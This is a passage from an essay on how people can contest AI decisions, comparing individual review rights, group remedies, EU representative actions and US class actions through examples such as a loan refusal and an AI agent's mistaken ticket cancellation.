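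The article also argues that a group can sometimes prove a harm that none of its members can prove alone. The late diagnoses are an example. In a single case, a court could make the developer pay all the patients in proportion to the probability that its chatbot harmed them. This would supply the missing proof of cause, but judges would have to accept statistical evidence that they have often distrusted, and legislators might have to change the liability rules.

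Class actions come after the harm, so a lawsuit over a disaster would meet the same limit as any other claim for damages.

### Who has to answer

A group with standing still has to choose a defendant. *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* describes a model that Meta trains and releases openly. A healthcare company adapts it, a hospital licenses the product, and a clinician uses it on a patient who is then harmed. Any of the four could be liable, depending on the law.

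Balayn, Pi and colleagues (2024), in *From Stem to Stern*, propose studying how people can contest AI along this chain, from the data centre and the workers who label data to the finished product. They ask who should answer a challenge when many companies have contributed to an output, and how communities could contest AI together. The paper is a plan for a research workshop and offers questions and examples, but no tested procedure.

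The idea would help Omar if each company had to accept his complaint and pass it to whichever company could fix the problem. The airline could then forward the complaint to the travel company, which could tell the AI company that its model had misread a message. Omar would not need to understand how the companies were connected.

Looking at the whole chain also broadens what people can contest. Balayn and colleagues mention activists in Chile, Ireland and the Netherlands who have protested against data centres, and British students who demonstrated in 2020 against exam grades set by an algorithm, with signs saying that it did not know them. The government abandoned those grades within a week of publishing them. The students had a powerful way to contest their grades without a special legal right, but they all received their results on the same day and knew that an algorithm was responsible,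 an advantage few groups affected by AI have.

### The proposals in three cases

The table applies the proposals to a loan refusal, an agent's cancellation of a ticket and a frontier model that could help attackers shut down hospitals.

| Proposal | Loan refusal | Omar's ticket | Dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual review | The bank corrects her record and may lend | A company can replace the ticket, if he finds the right one in time | No decision to review |
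| Case like SyRI | Possible only if the state runs the system | Possible only if the state runs the agent | Could attack a state's failure to regulate, with much weaker evidence |
| Smuha's rights | Cover a public lender, but not a private bank | Do not cover a private company | Would let anyone challenge an official approval, if the law required one |
| Group right to contest | The bank rechecks everyone refused for the same reason | The company changes what its agent may cancel | Could lead to a recall once people can show harm |
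| EU representative action | A court can prohibit the practice | A court can prohibit cancellations without notice, if they break a listed law | Possible on paper, untested |
| US class action | Strong if one program refused everyone | Weak, unless the claim targets the agent's permissions | Comes after the disaster |

Collective measures have the clearest advantage in Omar's case, because a review would not stop the agent from cancelling another friend's ticket. An order against the practice would protect that friend, but it would not help Omar if he was already at the airport, so he also needs a quick review.

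None of the proposals gives a private citizen a dependable way to stop the release of a dangerous model. The rights Smuha proposes come closest, but they rely on an approval procedure that the AI Act does not contain.

### Why an individual right as well

Kaminski and Urban noticed that American proposals focused on checking whole systems in advance, and they argued for an individual right to contest AI decisions "instead—or really, in addition". Their model is due process, the American constitutional principle that the government must follow a fair procedure before it takes something important from a person. They would extend it to decisions by private companies.

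One reason to keep review rights is dignity, since a review lets the loan applicant answer the bank that judged her. Review also corrects errors that only she can easily detect, because she has the receipt for her old debt. It can make a refusal more legitimate, since someone who has had a fair chance to object may accept a decision she dislikes. Regulators can also learn from complaints where a system fails. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) consider contestability a valuable way to discover systemic errors in government decisions.

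Regulators can learn from complaints only if somebody collects them. Article 22 does not require a bank to report how many refusals its staff have overturned, so a bank could fix the same mistake 300 times without any authority finding out. A duty to publish these figures would cost little, and it would let regulators use the results of individual reviews to oversee the system as a whole.

Kaminski and Urban classify the possible designs by whether a law sets precise rules for the procedure or leaves it to a general standard, and by whether it provides only a procedure or also gives the person a substantive right to a certain result. They compare the GDPR with the procedures for disputing credit card charges, copyright claims and search results.

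The GDPR requires the bank to let the applicant contest a refusal, but does not set out how much evidence she needs or what happens while her challenge is pending. American law on disputed credit card charges is much more specific. The customer has 60 days to object in writing, and the card company must acknowledge the objection within 30 days and resolve it within two billing cycles. It may not try to collect the disputed amount while it investigates.

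That last rule would suit AI agents. If the airline had to hold Omar's seat for 48 hours after an automated cancellation, a review could still get him on the flight. Precise rules like this work best for common, similar disputes. A benefits claim that depends on a medical history needs a looser standard and a reviewer with more time.

### The burden on the person

An individual right helps those who use it. To use it, a person has to learn that a machine was involved, understand the explanation, gather evidence and write to the correct organisation, often soon after losing a job or a benefit.

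Appeals can make a system less accurate. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* describes wealthy parents who challenge low grades that their children deserved. If human reviewers give in, the number of wrong grades rises.

The same can happen with loans. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them wrongly, and 100 people appeal. Only 10 of the 100 were wrongly refused, because the others who were wrongly refused do not know how to appeal. The reviewer corrects 8 of these 10 mistakes but also approves 20 loans that the bank was right to refuse. The number of wrong decisions rises from 50 to

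50 − 8 + 20 = 62.

If 40 of the 100 had been wrongly refused and the reviewer was equally reliable, he would correct 32 mistakes and make about 13 new ones. So the effect of appeals depends on who appeals and how well the reviewer examines the evidence. Clear explanations help with both. An applicant who reads that the bank counted a debt she has paid knows that she has a good case, and her receipt makes the reviewer less likely to get it wrong.

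Psyche therefore recommends an appeal that examines how the tool performs overall. Such an appeal could examine whether the designers accepted a high error rate, which Psyche considers plausible for MiDAS, the software Michigan used to detect unemployment fraud. Reviewing a whole system might also make better use of staff. The company with 1,000 agents would need 125 full-time reviewers to answer individual complaints, but a few of them might prevent more mistakes by finding out why the agents keep cancelling the wrong bookings.

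This objection is strong where errors follow a pattern, but weaker where a mistake concerns one person and may not show up in tests of the whole system. A credit score is calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the people given a 20% risk of default do default. Suppose 1,000 people have that score and 200 default. The software counted cleared debts as unpaid for 50 of the 1,000, and only 2 of those 50 default. The other 950 account for 198 defaults, a rate of 20.8%. An auditor would find the score well calibrated, although it greatly overstated the risk for the 50.

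### Whether anyone wants replacement

Hardly anyone in this debate proposes abolishing individual review. Smuha calls her remedies complementary. Kaminski and Malgieri regard group participation as necessary but not sufficient, and say an accountable system also needs individual rights, among other things. *Position* calls the right to contest decisions important but asks for a broader one. Psyche comes closest to proposing abolition because it prefers a systemic appeal to an individualised one, but it says only that review should not focus "solely" on single cases.

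A supporter of full replacement could propose a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead of a human one, but this would leave the 50 people with wrong records without a remedy. The proposal would make sense if overall accuracy were the only goal and the data were reliable.

*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) defends the individual claim on different grounds, arguing that a person can have a right to be treated as an exception even to a data-driven rule. An applicant refused under one reasonable scoring rule may be approved under another. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) argues that nobody should induce vulnerable people to give up basic rights because a calculation predicts they would be better off overall.

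The underlying disagreement is about what review is for. If its purpose is to reduce errors, a bank that could prevent more of them by auditing its software has a reason to move staff from appeals to audits. If the bank owes an applicant a hearing because it has judged her, it still owes her one however good its audits are, although better audits should reduce the number of people who need a hearing. Accuracy can be measured, so evidence could settle much of the question of whether audits prevent more errors than appeals, but it cannot settle how much a hearing is worth to someone who loses anyway.

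Legislators can replace individual review without arguing for the change, by leaving review out of a law. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act imposed obligations but created no new individual rights. Europeans still had Article 22 of the GDPR, so the omission harmed them less than it would harm people in a country with no general right to review. Colorado's 2024 act gave people an appeal but left enforcement to the state's attorney general, so an applicant whose appeal was ignored by a bank could not have sued under the act.
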